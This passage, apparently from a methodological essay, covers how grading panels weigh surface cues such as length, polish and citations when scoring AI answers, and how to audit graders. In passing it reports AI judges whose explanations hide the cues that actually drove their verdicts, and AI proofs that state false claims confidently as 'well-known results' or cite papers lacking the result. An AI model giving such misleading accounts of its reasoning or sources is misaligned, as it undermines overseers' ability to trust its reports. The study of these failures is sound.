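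The way developers train reasoning models may be one reason for this surplus text. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. On average, they could remove the last 61% to 93% of the steps in a correct solution, depending on the model and benchmark, and still get the right answer. They point out that the usual training reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so extra steps don't lower it. The relationship between length and accuracy varied by model. Accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1's longest reasoning but stayed nearly flat for Qwen3-Thinking's.

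Some strong models, though, write more when they are right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examined written proofs, which are final answers and so closer to what a panel grades. Most models' correct proofs were shorter than their average proof, but those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and a few others were longer. GPT-5 also wrote more when it was right on the Korean questions in KAIO. A panel can't assume that a reversal found in small models will hold for the model it is grading.

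The closest comparison to the pharmacist's case is a radiology study by Farajiamiri and colleagues, in which 34 models answered 169 multiple-choice questions. The median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for incorrect ones. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 for correct responses and 668 for incorrect ones. Length was practically useless for telling right responses from wrong ones, with an AUC of about .52 without the report and .50 with it. However, pooling the models could hide opposite relationships between length and correctness in individual models, and picking an option can be done in fewer words than writing a treatment plan.

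### Hard questions get long answers

Most of these studies compared answers to different questions, so their results may be partly due to hard questions getting both longer answers and more errors.

Suppose half the questions in a batch are easy, with answers of about 300 words that are right 90% of the time, and the other half are hard, with answers of about 900 words that are right 50% of the time. Suppose also that small differences in length between answers to the same question are unrelated to correctness. Length then correlates with correctness at about −.44 over the whole batch, but a grader comparing answers of 850 and 950 words to the same hard question has no reason to prefer the shorter one. The average length of the answers to each question would help a panel decide which questions need more checking time, but length shouldn't affect the score of any particular answer.

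Su and colleagues have good evidence that difficulty by itself lengthens outputs. They looked at competition problems that DeepScaleR solved in all ten attempts. Its outputs averaged 1,691 tokens on the problems that a second model also solved every time, and 2,833 tokens on those that the second model sometimes failed. All of DeepScaleR's outputs on these problems were correct, so error can't explain the difference.

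Comparing outputs for the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Su and colleagues ranked the ten outputs for each problem from shortest to longest, then calculated accuracy at each rank. Every problem supplies one output to each rank, so hard problems can't be overrepresented among the long outputs. Across the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy peaked at the shortest output in one, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in the last, then declined. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the relation between length and error, at least for these two small models. But the shortest output was usually not the most accurate, which a linear correlation wouldn't show.

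Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and models on the same problems. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. Some failures were short and involved little work, which suggests that people had given up. The models reasoned longer when they failed, and on a set of intuitive reasoning problems, their successful reasoning was about 28% shorter than failed reasoning on the same problem. A grader used to judging people could therefore mistake a model's long reasoning for a sign of success, if the reasoning is visible.

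The result didn't hold on a third task, which tested relational reasoning, when Wang analysed the models separately from the people. Successful reasoning was longer there, though each model had made only five to eight errors. Wang also had only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison is between different models, and a weak model that rambles and makes mistakes could produce the pattern on its own.

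Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, avoided both problems by changing only the length they asked for. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The researchers used a language model to split each text into separate facts and check them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. The model's verdicts matched people's on 89% of 786 sampled facts. As the texts got longer, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions.

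They also tested whether early mistakes cause later ones, by inserting a false first sentence and letting the model continue. In the later sentences, 91.2% of facts were supported, compared with 90.8% when they left the first sentence unchanged. Their explanation is that the model uses up what it knows well and then has to add details it is less sure of. This is the clearest evidence about final answers, but it comes from one older model that was told how long to write. A model that chooses its own length may write more because it knows more.

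| Study | Text measured | Answers compared | Longer outputs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Final answers, mostly a few words | To different questions | Usually less accurate |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reasoning and answer together | To different questions | More often wrong |
| Su and colleagues | Reasoning and answer together | To the same question | More often wrong, except at the short end |
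| *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* | Final proofs | To different problems | More often wrong for most models, less often for several strong ones |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues | Whole response | To different questions | Right about as often |
| Wang | Reasoning only | To the same question, by different models | More often wrong on two of three tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Final answer | To the same question, at set lengths | Slightly less accurate per fact |

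None of the studies in the table isolates padding. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their three-token limit applies to any extra words, including informative ones.

### Scoring coverage instead of words

A longer answer is sometimes better because the task requires a lot of content. If a question asks for every interaction between an antibiotic and a patient's other drugs, and there are eight, a two-line answer will be incomplete.

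Whether length then looks like a good or bad sign depends on what the panel means by "correct". If the biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study contain 12 facts per 100 words and errors are independent, a 100-word biography with 94.5% of its facts correct has about a 51% chance (.945¹²) of containing no errors. A 500-word biography has 60 facts, of which 90.5% are correct, so its chance is about 0.25% (.905⁶⁰). (Errors were nearly independent, correlating at only about .1 between neighbouring facts and hardly at all between facts further apart.) But the long biography also contains about 54 correct facts on average, compared with 11 in the short one. Length therefore has strongly negative validity here if a single error makes an answer wrong, but strongly positive validity if the panel counts correct facts.

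In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about .7. But the benchmark's developers think the correlation mostly reflects the models' ability, and GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. Comparing whole models therefore doesn't settle how much length itself contributes to accuracy.

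A panel can score coverage by listing the points a complete answer needs before anyone reads the answers. For the pharmacist's question, these might be the estimated clearance, the dose, the interval between doses, the relevant interactions, and what to monitor. Each point earns credit once, whether the answer makes it in five words or fifty. A correct statement that isn't on the list earns nothing, unless the panel decides the list was incomplete and rescores every answer. A wrong statement loses marks according to the harm it could do, and a wrong dose may fail the whole answer.

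Length affects the score only through what the extra words contain. If a 250-word answer and a 900-word answer both cover four of the five points correctly, they get the same coverage score. If the longer one also covers monitoring, it gets one more point, and if it invents an interaction, it loses marks.

The list needs a rule for answers that hedge by listing several options. An answer that says to give the drug "every 12 or 24 hours" contains the right interval, but the pharmacist couldn't act on it. It should get credit only if it commits to one interval or explains when each applies. Without this rule, a coverage score would reward the habit that Zhang and colleagues associated with uncertainty.

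Imposing a word limit is simpler, but it can cut necessary content and doesn't make errors easy to spot. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people rejected about 54% of medium-length wrong answers, 31% of long ones and 25% of short ones.

A panel can test whether its graders reward padding, much as it tests adjudicators for a bias toward style. Some graders score long answers as written, and others score the same answers with only the padding removed. If the shortened versions get lower coverage scores on average, the graders are still giving credit for padding.

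## Finding out which cues graders rely on

How much graders rely on a cue has to be measured separately from how well the cue predicts correctness. A panel can regress each grader's scores on the coded cues, which requires only ordinary grading. Or it can alter one cue in an answer, keep the content the same and see whether the score changes.

### Estimating each grader's weights

The regression is the grader's side of the lens model, and researchers call it policy capturing. The panel takes about 200 answers that it has already coded and checked and that resemble its usual work. Each grader scores all of them alone, under the usual time limit and without seeing the verdicts. The analyst then converts scores and cues to standard deviations and fits this equation for each grader separately:

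score = w₁·length + w₂·organization + w₃·technical terms + … + leftover

Each w is the weight the grader gives one cue when the others are held constant, and R_s, the closeness of the fit, measures the grader's consistency.

Matching compares these weights with the weights v₁, v₂ and so on from the regression that predicts correctness. If the cues are unrelated to each other, then

G = Σwᵢvᵢ / (√Σwᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

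In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) use this formula, called cosine similarity, to compare the weights of language models with those of a court and a lender.

Suppose the pharmacist gives polish a weight of .50 and a substantive check a weight of .30, and the two cues are uncorrelated. R_s is then √(.50² + .30²), or .58. The table shows what happens if the pharmacist keeps these weights while the cues' relation to correctness changes. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that C is zero.

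| Answers | Weight of polish in predicting correctness | Weight of the check | R_e | G | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .40 | .50 | .64 | .94 | .35 |
| AI, polish uninformative | .00 | .50 | .50 | .51 | .15 |
| AI, polish reversed | −.20 | .50 | .54 | .16 | .05 |

From the second row to the third, R_e rises slightly, so the further loss in accuracy comes entirely from G.

Weights estimated for a single grader are imprecise. With 200 answers, six cues and a consistency of .80, a weight has a standard error of about .04 if its cue is unrelated to the others. If the cue correlates at .80 with another, as length and headings might, the standard error rises to about .07. With the same correlation and only 100 answers, it is about .10. Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which makes weights steadier by pulling them toward zero but tends to understate them.

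Pooling the graders gives more precision but can hide the differences between them that the panel most needs to know about. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, fitted one regression to the ratings of five admissions officers. It allowed each officer a different average but gave all five the same weights. That suited their purpose of building an average measure of essay quality. But if one grader has a weight of +.30 on length and another has −.30, the pooled weight is zero.

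Even the pooled weights were uncertain. The largest weight was for answering the essay prompt, at .48 rating points per point of the predictor (95% confidence interval .01 to .94). The predictors were themselves a language model's scores for qualities such as clarity and voice, so the weights partly measure how far the officers agreed with that model. Cues that a program can compute by rule avoid this problem. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses several, including word counts, readability formulas and counts of connecting words.

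Weights don't show how strict a grader is. In Weller and Barkett's lending task, five models judged the same 600 cases. Their accuracy ranged only from 44% to 54%, but the share of applicants they rated as good risks ranged from 5.5% to 68%. A person's weights may also drift during a long session, whereas a program like e-rater applies the same weights to every essay. The panel should therefore give each grader the answers in a different random order and compare the weights from the first and second halves of the session.

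### What graders say they reward

Asking graders what they look for is easier and can suggest cues to add to the list, but their explanations are sometimes only loosely connected to their scores. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts in three rounds. In the first round, evaluators rated the answers on many separate criteria. In the second, they also answered questions about clarity and satisfaction. In the third, they were asked to report errors, and the prompts were designed to mislead, some by referring to things that didn't exist. Two analysts judged the answers themselves before looking for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments.

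Evaluators sometimes gave a high score with a negative comment. In one case, all three gave the same score for different reasons: one thought the answer was out of date, another thought it was incomplete and the third thought it was off topic. They also confused the criteria, for example by sometimes writing about depth or how recent the information was in their comments on correctness. Asking for a separate correctness score therefore doesn't ensure that the score measures correctness.

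The evaluators treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. In another case, Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter mentioned in the prompt didn't exist, but then listed changes as if there were something to compare. The analysts considered this misleading, but no evaluator reported it.

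This was a small, qualitative study. The evaluators were three academics on the research team, and the analysts interpreted comments instead of estimating how much weight each cue carried. They also had to drop the criteria on sources from the first round because of a mistake in pasting the citations. The study suggests habits that a panel should look for, but it can't show how common they are.

Larger studies have found different effects of references on graders. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of being preferred about as much as supporting ones (coefficients of .27 and .29). In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, supporting citations made an answer more likely to be preferred, while irrelevant ones made it less likely. *On the Role of Citations in Preference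 Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer in total, and penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list. People can evidently tell good references from bad ones in some settings, so a panel shouldn't assume that its own graders just count them.

Researchers can test a judge's explanations more strictly when the judge is a language model, because they can repeat a judgment with one detail changed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. On factual questions, swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two other models mentioned the dates about half the time and still shifted by 32 and 37 points.

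A judge may also recognize a cue without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) asked models which of two conflicting sources had the better record, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the better source almost perfectly. The swap made no overall difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choices but completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's. Human graders may be more accurate than these models about which cues they use, but a panel can only find out by comparing the cues they report with the scores they give.

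### When cues occur together

Regression can make a grader appear to use a cue that the grader ignores. Suppose a grader ignores polish but checks the content well enough for the scores to correlate with correctness at .60. If polish correlates with correctness at .45 in the batch, it will correlate with the scores at .27 (.45 × .60). The analyst can reduce this error by including whether each answer is right or wrong in the regression, or by analysing right and wrong answers separately. But some wrong answers are nearly right, and if those are also more polished, polish may still correlate with the scores.

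*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar problem with six models as judges. For every judge, the median correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was between .60 and .74. But three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters had a mean score of .875, while three sets averaging about 520 characters had a mean of .868. The paper attributes the correlation within questions to longer answers covering more of the marking criteria. This is plausible, though the short and long sets came from different models, which may have differed in other ways.

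Expert preferences are just as hard to interpret. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared models' answers to medical questions. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In a regression that also included formatting and a rating for each model, length barely affected preference, but bold text and lists still did. *MedArena* concludes that length contributes little to perceived quality.

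That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on French-language answers, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. If two features nearly always rise together, a regression has few answers it can use to tell which one the clinicians liked. And if the preferred models also write longer answers, some of the effect of length can be counted in those models' ratings instead.

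In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), human graders gave captions about one more point for every 100 extra characters, twice as much as ChatGPT did, but the longer captions may have been better. Neither this study nor those of clinicians' and French users' preferences held correctness constant while varying length or formatting, so a panel can't use them to predict how many points its own graders would give for padding.

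### Changing one cue at a time

The second method isolates a cue from everything that usually comes with it. The panel takes answers it has already established as correct or incorrect and writes a second version of each, changing one surface cue but keeping the facts, figures and reasoning the same. For example, it might improve the prose of an answer that gives the wrong antibiotic dose, or pad a correct answer with sentences that repeat earlier points. If scores change by more than chance would explain, the rewriting caused the change.

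Asking a model for a longer answer won't produce a suitable pair. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to clinical questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and its scores rose too. But the researchers noted that the instruction had changed the content as well as the length. Comparing a model's answers before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, has the same problem.

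To check the pairs, a specialist who doesn't know which cue the panel is testing should list the claims in each version. The panel should discard any pair whose lists differ. It should also code all the surface cues again, because improving the prose often makes it longer.

As in the tests for padding and for biased adjudicators, different graders should score the two versions, with each grader getting as many originals as altered answers. The panel mixes these with ordinary answers so that graders don't start looking for signs of rewriting. It should include both right and wrong answers, because polish may affect them differently. These invented results are average scores out of 10:

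| Answers | Plain version | Polished version | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |

Here polish raises the scores of wrong answers three times as much as those of right ones, which narrows the gap between them from 3.0 points to 2.2. With a pass mark of 5, polish moves the average wrong answer from a fail to a pass. A panel that rewrote only correct answers would have seen just a small, seemingly harmless preference for polish.

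The panel's average effect is much easier to estimate than one grader's. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a grader scores 20 plain and 20 polished answers, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.63, so an effect of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. With ten graders and balanced versions, the standard error for the panel is at most about 0.20.

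The panel can get similar precision for one grader by having that grader score both versions of 40 answers, with several weeks between the two versions. The standard error is about .21 if the two sets of scores correlate at .78, which is the average for professionals who judge the same cases twice. The grader may remember an answer and repeat the earlier score, which would hide the effect.

A rewritten answer may also be unlike anything graders normally see, and Brunswik's rule about generalizing only to what one has sampled applies here too. The panel therefore needs both methods. If length has a large weight in the regression but padding doesn't raise scores, graders are probably rewarding something that usually comes with length, such as coverage. If padding raises scores, they are giving credit for words that add nothing.

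### Suspicion of polished writing

Graders who know how well language models write may make the opposite error and mark down answers that read like AI. Isley and colleagues studied this at a master's program in public policy that forbids applicants to use AI. Five admissions officers each rated the quality of up to 100 essays and estimated, on a six-point scale, how likely each was to be AI-written. A commercial detector had classified half of the essays as AI-written and half as human-written.

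The officers' estimates separated the AI half of the essays from the human half with an AUC of .70, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The published percentages imply that they leaned toward "AI" in about 71% of their ratings of AI essays and 33% of their ratings of human ones. At the same rates, if only a fifth of the essays came from AI, about 65% of those the officers suspected would be human.

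Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. After adjustment for model-scored quality, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background, each step up the suspicion scale went with a rating 0.11 points lower. Across the whole suspicion scale, the difference was about half a point on a six-point scale. The detector's verdict made no clear difference once the regression included suspicion. The penalty therefore seems to have depended on whether an essay looked AI-written to the officer, so human writers could incur it too.

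The adjustment for quality was imperfect because the model-based measure correlated at .70 with the officers' average ratings, so it missed some of what they valued. An officer might also have suspected an essay because it seemed empty, in which case low quality caused the suspicion. Officers may also have been enforcing the ban on AI, which a panel judging only correctness has no reason to do.

An experiment with fixed texts gives firmer evidence that beliefs about authorship can change judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose which of two passages, one human and one AI-written, better matched a literary style. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. They therefore chose it almost 14 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. Labels may affect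 judgments of correctness less than judgments of style, but a panel can test this by swapping labels on answers it has already checked.

A grader can thus go from trusting polish to distrusting it. This can happen even when the grader knows that every answer came from AI, if they still most distrust the answers that sound most typical of AI. That distrust appears in the regression as a negative weight on polish. If half of a panel trusts polish and the other half distrusts it, the average effect of rewriting can be close to zero even though every grader is making an error.

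### Automated pre-scoring

Some panels have a language model score answers before the human graders see them, and the weight that model gives each cue needs the same audit. Laubrock ran a lens analysis of four small models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Together, fifteen cues were moderately good predictors of whether a review was genuine, with an R_e of .56. The analysis compared the models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

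After post-training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this cue had a validity of only .03. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue at −.33. Reviews with more of these pronouns were more often fake. The models' internal states contained enough information for simple classifiers to separate genuine from fake reviews well, but the models' answers were still close to chance.

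Post-training affected matching differently across models. G fell from .83 to .26 in one and rose from .17 to .53 in another, so a panel should repeat the audit whenever it changes models or versions. These models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show that length itself caused the verdicts.

Laubrock also found that models can associate AI writing with the wrong features. In German chat messages, three of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. But the human messages had more long words and adjectives, and matching was as low as −.61. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype from descriptions of earlier assistants. A grader who learned to spot AI text a few years ago could have the same problem.

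Using several models on a panel doesn't necessarily prevent errors, because agreement among conversational models may partly reflect a shared mistake. Among hotel reviews of the same kind (positive or negative), the average correlation between five such models' judgments rose from .36 before post-training to .52 afterward.

The panel can easily run both methods on a pre-scoring model, since the model can score thousands of rewritten pairs with no memory of earlier ones. To test whether the pre-scores influence graders, the panel can hide them from a random half of the graders for each answer. If padding raises human scores more when graders can see the pre-score, the model's bias toward length is affecting the panel's grades.

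## Deciding which cues to discount and which to keep

Once a panel knows how well each cue predicts correctness and how much its graders rely on each one, the panel has to decide which weights to change. An invented example shows what the panel gains or loses with each choice. In the example, C is zero and there are four uncorrelated cues with equal spread: vocabulary, organization, length, and a check of the decisive step (the step the conclusion depends on most).

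| Cue | Validity in human answers | Validity in AI answers | Grader's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .30 | .00 | .35 |
| Organization | .30 | .00 | .35 |
| Length | .40 | −.20 | .45 |
| Decisive step | .50 | .50 | .45 |

Because the cues are uncorrelated, each validity is also the cue's weight in the regression that predicts correctness. Predictability and consistency are then square roots of sums of squares:

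R_e (human) = √(.30² + .30² + .40² + .50²) = .768

R_e (AI) = √(.20² + .50²) = .539

R_s = √(.35² + .35² + .45² + .45²) = .806

Achievement is the sum of each weight times its validity:

r_a (human) = .35 × .30 + .35 × .30 + .45 × .40 + .45 × .50 = .615

r_a (AI) = .35 × 0 + .35 × 0 + .45 × (−.20) + .45 × .50 = .135

Dividing each achievement by R_e × R_s gives the matching, G, which is .99 for human answers and .31 for AI answers. The grader weights the cues almost perfectly for human writing but uses the same weights for AI answers.

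Even if matching had stayed at .99, achievement on AI answers would have been only .43, because the cues carry less information there. Nobody can recover that part of the loss with these four cues. The drop from .43 to .135 comes from the weights, so the panel can reduce it by reweighting the cues.

Vocabulary and organization add nothing to the sum for AI answers, but rewarding them still does harm because together they produce about a quarter of the variance in the scores (.35² + .35² = .245), and none of that variance is related to correctness.

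### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five sets of weights, all scaled so that R_s stays at .806. The last column is for a batch of half human and half AI answers, assuming that both halves have the same share of correct answers and the same average and spread on each cue.

| Weights | r_a, AI answers | r_a, human answers | r_a, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .135 | .615 | .375 |
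| Length dropped | .271 | .524 | .398 |
| All three surface cues dropped | .403 | .403 | .403 |
| Ideal for AI answers, with length reversed | .434 | .255 | .344 |
| All three surface cues reversed | .315 | −.165 | .075 |

Dropping the three surface cues triples achievement on AI answers and brings it within .03 of the ideal. Reversing their weights also works better than leaving them unchanged, but not as well as dropping the cues, because the grader then penalizes good vocabulary and organization, which are unrelated to correctness in these answers. On human answers, a grader with reversed weights would tend to score wrong answers above right ones.

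Keeping R_s at .806 is a demanding assumption because the weight on the decisive step has to rise from .45 to .806. The grader must check that step more carefully or let it count for more. If the grader only stops rewarding surface cues, and the leftover variance in the scores stays at .35, consistency falls to .45 / √(.45² + .35), or .61. Achievement on AI answers is then .30, still more than twice the original .135.

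Dropping the surface cues also lowers achievement on human answers, from .615 to .403. This matters when a panel grades a mixed batch without knowing who wrote which answers. If a share p of the batch comes from AI, the unchanged weights achieve .615 − .48p, which falls below .403 once p exceeds about .44. Below that share, the unchanged weights are better overall, though they still do badly on the AI answers. Reversing the length cue does better than dropping all three surface cues only when AI answers make up more than about 83% of the batch.

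A panel could use separate weights if it told graders the source of each answer. But graders might then mark answers down just for coming from AI.

### A rule for each cue

To decide about a single cue, a panel can compare dropping it with giving it its ideal weight. Suppose the other cues together have a predictability of .50, and the panel believes that this one has a validity of size v in a certain direction. If the panel is right, R_e rises to √(.50² + v²). If the validity has the same size but the opposite direction, achievement is

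R_s × (.50² − v²) / √(.50² + v²)

With R_s at .806, the gains and losses compared with dropping the cue are:

| Size of validity | Gain if the direction is right | Loss if the direction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .008 | .024 |
| .20 | .031 | .089 |
| .30 | .067 | .182 |
| .40 | .113 | .290 |

The loss is 2.5 to 3 times the gain in every row. Using the cue at full weight therefore helps on average only if the panel has at least about a 75% chance of being right about the cue's direction. A smaller weight would reduce both the gain and the loss.

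This suggests discounting any cue whose validity in AI answers is near zero, since even perfect use of a cue with a validity of .10 adds less than .01. A panel should reverse a cue only if the effect is large, perhaps .30 or more, and has the same direction in nearly all the models it grades, and then only in batches it knows come mostly from AI. It should keep a cue that predicts correctness in the same direction in both human and AI answers. These cutoffs are judgment calls, and a panel with many more answers could set them lower.

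In the example, vocabulary and organization clearly fail this test, and the decisive step passes. Length, at −.20, is strong enough that a panel might want to reverse it, but doing so would gain at most .03. The −.20 is also uncertain. The 200 answers are equivalent to about 125 independent ones, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.37 to −.03.

Graders also can't learn much about one model's habits from another's. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. GPT-6 Astra's proofs averaged 375 words and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 702. A fixed penalty for length would have scored Fable's proofs lower on average, even though an automated check found no errors in either set.

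If developers train models on the panel's scores, a penalty for length will also make answers shorter, which may change how well length predicts correctness, the basis for the penalty. Leaving length out of the scores doesn't push models toward shorter answers.

Real cues overlap, so the panel should apply the rule to groups of cues that occur together. If headings correlate with length at .80, a grader who ignores length but rewards headings will still favour most of the same answers.

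### Polish and false claims in proof grading

Mathematical proofs are a good place to test substantive checks because many have no short final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to judge the argument itself. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician who helps run First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, said of the errors in the project's first round, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" In a proof written by a person, correct use of such terms would have ruled out the mistake.

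Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 machine-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They built an automated grader by giving the model o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. To see where the grader went wrong, they read 50 proofs on which its score had repeatedly differed from the experts' by two points or more.

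Some proofs received too many points because their sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. Others used elaborate frameworks without establishing the conditions that made them valid. In one, Gemini based its argument on a height function but never verified that certain paths don't cross, which the proof required. The grader erred in both directions, giving more than one point too many to 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too few to 12.2%.

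Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave poor proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. It also gave good proofs 0.8 points less than it did with that material, so its scores separated good proofs from poor ones less well. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs whose scores differed most with and without the material, and 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. One proof got 7 points without the material and 1 with it.

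The researchers selected these cases because the graders disagreed, and they don't report how many correct proofs were equally sophisticated, so the 80% doesn't measure how well sophistication predicts error. The cases do show that a grader without a reference can give nearly full marks to a wrong proof that looks advanced. The grader was a program, so a panel would have to test its own members separately.

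### Checks that may keep their value

Five kinds of check are plausible replacements for surface cues. They differ in cost and in how much a pass or failure proves.

| Check | Main cost | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | Expert time, from minutes to a day or more | The argument fails, unless the repair is easy | Errors elsewhere |
| Recomputed figures | Minutes, given the formula and inputs | The figure is wrong, and often the conclusion too | Whether the formula suits the case |
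| Agreement between premises and conclusion | One careful reading | At least one of them is wrong | Errors that are consistent throughout |
| Edge cases | Minutes to try, often longer to find | The claim is false as stated | Cases nobody tried |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Computing time and access to the model | At least one answer is wrong | Errors that the answers share |

None of the proof-grading studies below measures how well each check predicts correctness separately for human and AI answers. Most of their evidence is referees' impressions and individual cases, which is enough to choose checks for a trial but not to decide how much weight each check should get.

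### The decisive step

The best reason to check the decisive step first is that AI proofs often seem weakest there. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Referees repeatedly reported that the systems worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A grader who samples a few passages at random will therefore mostly see the careful parts.

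Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models tested on *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of 77 research-level problems, typically made a single false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier. The models stated it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Such phrases could help a grader decide where to look, but they shouldn't lower the score by themselves, because correct proofs also rely on well-known results.

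This check can take a lot of expert time. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch at a two-day meeting, writing two or three reports on each. If they all worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. A panel can reduce this time by identifying the decisive step before grading starts. Ma and colleagues do this in their marking schemes, which give at least four of the seven points to the main idea and at most three to routine work.

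The scheme also has to prevent sound work elsewhere from offsetting a fatal error. The scale in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives no credit for steps that depend on a false central claim, but still credits valid independent parts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) records the first fatal error separately from repairable errors. For the pharmacist, a wrong conversion from kidney function to dose would be a fatal error, while a misspelled drug name usually wouldn't.

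Experts may also disagree about whether a step is sound. Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. Excluding judgments of "not sure" or "not applicable", graders agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of pairs, but on calculation errors in 70.4% and on faulty logic in 66.7%.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. If each grader independently found faulty logic in 40% of answers, they would agree 52% of the time (.40² + .60²). With the same 40% rate, 66.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about .31 between two graders' verdicts. If the combined verdict of many such graders correlated with correctness at .50, one grader's verdict would correlate at about .28 (.50 × √.31), and the average of two graders' verdicts at about .34.

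A check that would be excellent if done perfectly may be no better than a mediocre surface cue when one person does it alone. The remedy is to give the decisive step to two graders, or to define it more narrowly. "Is the logic sound?" leaves much more room for disagreement than "Does the dosing interval follow from the stated clearance?"

The graders had a sample solution, so they could often judge an end result by comparing two expressions. A panel with no answer key shouldn't expect to match their 93.7% agreement on end results.

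### Recomputed figures

Recomputing a figure is cheap and leaves little room for opinion. The pharmacist could check the creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which uses the patient's age, weight and blood creatinine. For a man of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, it gives

(140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 2.0) = 25 mL per minute

The pharmacist should take the inputs from the question. An answer may have correct arithmetic but a miscopied weight, and a grader who follows its working will repeat the mistake.

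A correctly calculated figure can also come from a formula that doesn't suit the case. Cockcroft–Gault assumes that creatinine is stable. If the patient's kidneys are failing quickly, creatinine lags behind the decline in kidney function, and the formula overestimates clearance. A grader who recomputes the figure with the same formula will get the same misleading result.

Research on proofs suggests that correct figures are useful but incomplete evidence of sound reasoning. Schmitt and colleagues added follow-up questions with short answers to many of their problems. Across the 40 questions scored both ways, the short-answer scores correlated at .51 with experts' scores for the main argument. Luong and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 65.6% on competition problems with short answers but 20.0% on advanced proofs. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the two sets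 had different problems. Still, guessing a short answer is often much easier than proving it.

### Premises and conclusions

An answer can contradict itself even when each paragraph reads well. In one proof that Ma and colleagues describe, the model analysed several cases correctly and then gave a final expression that conflicted with that analysis. In the pharmacist's case, an answer might calculate a clearance of 25 and then recommend the dose for patients with a clearance between 30 and 50.

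A grader can find such contradictions without outside references, but should compare the conclusion with the argument that the answer finally relies on. Some models try a wrong approach, abandon it, and then give a valid proof. Ma and colleagues' automated grader sometimes gave these proofs almost no credit because of the abandoned attempt.

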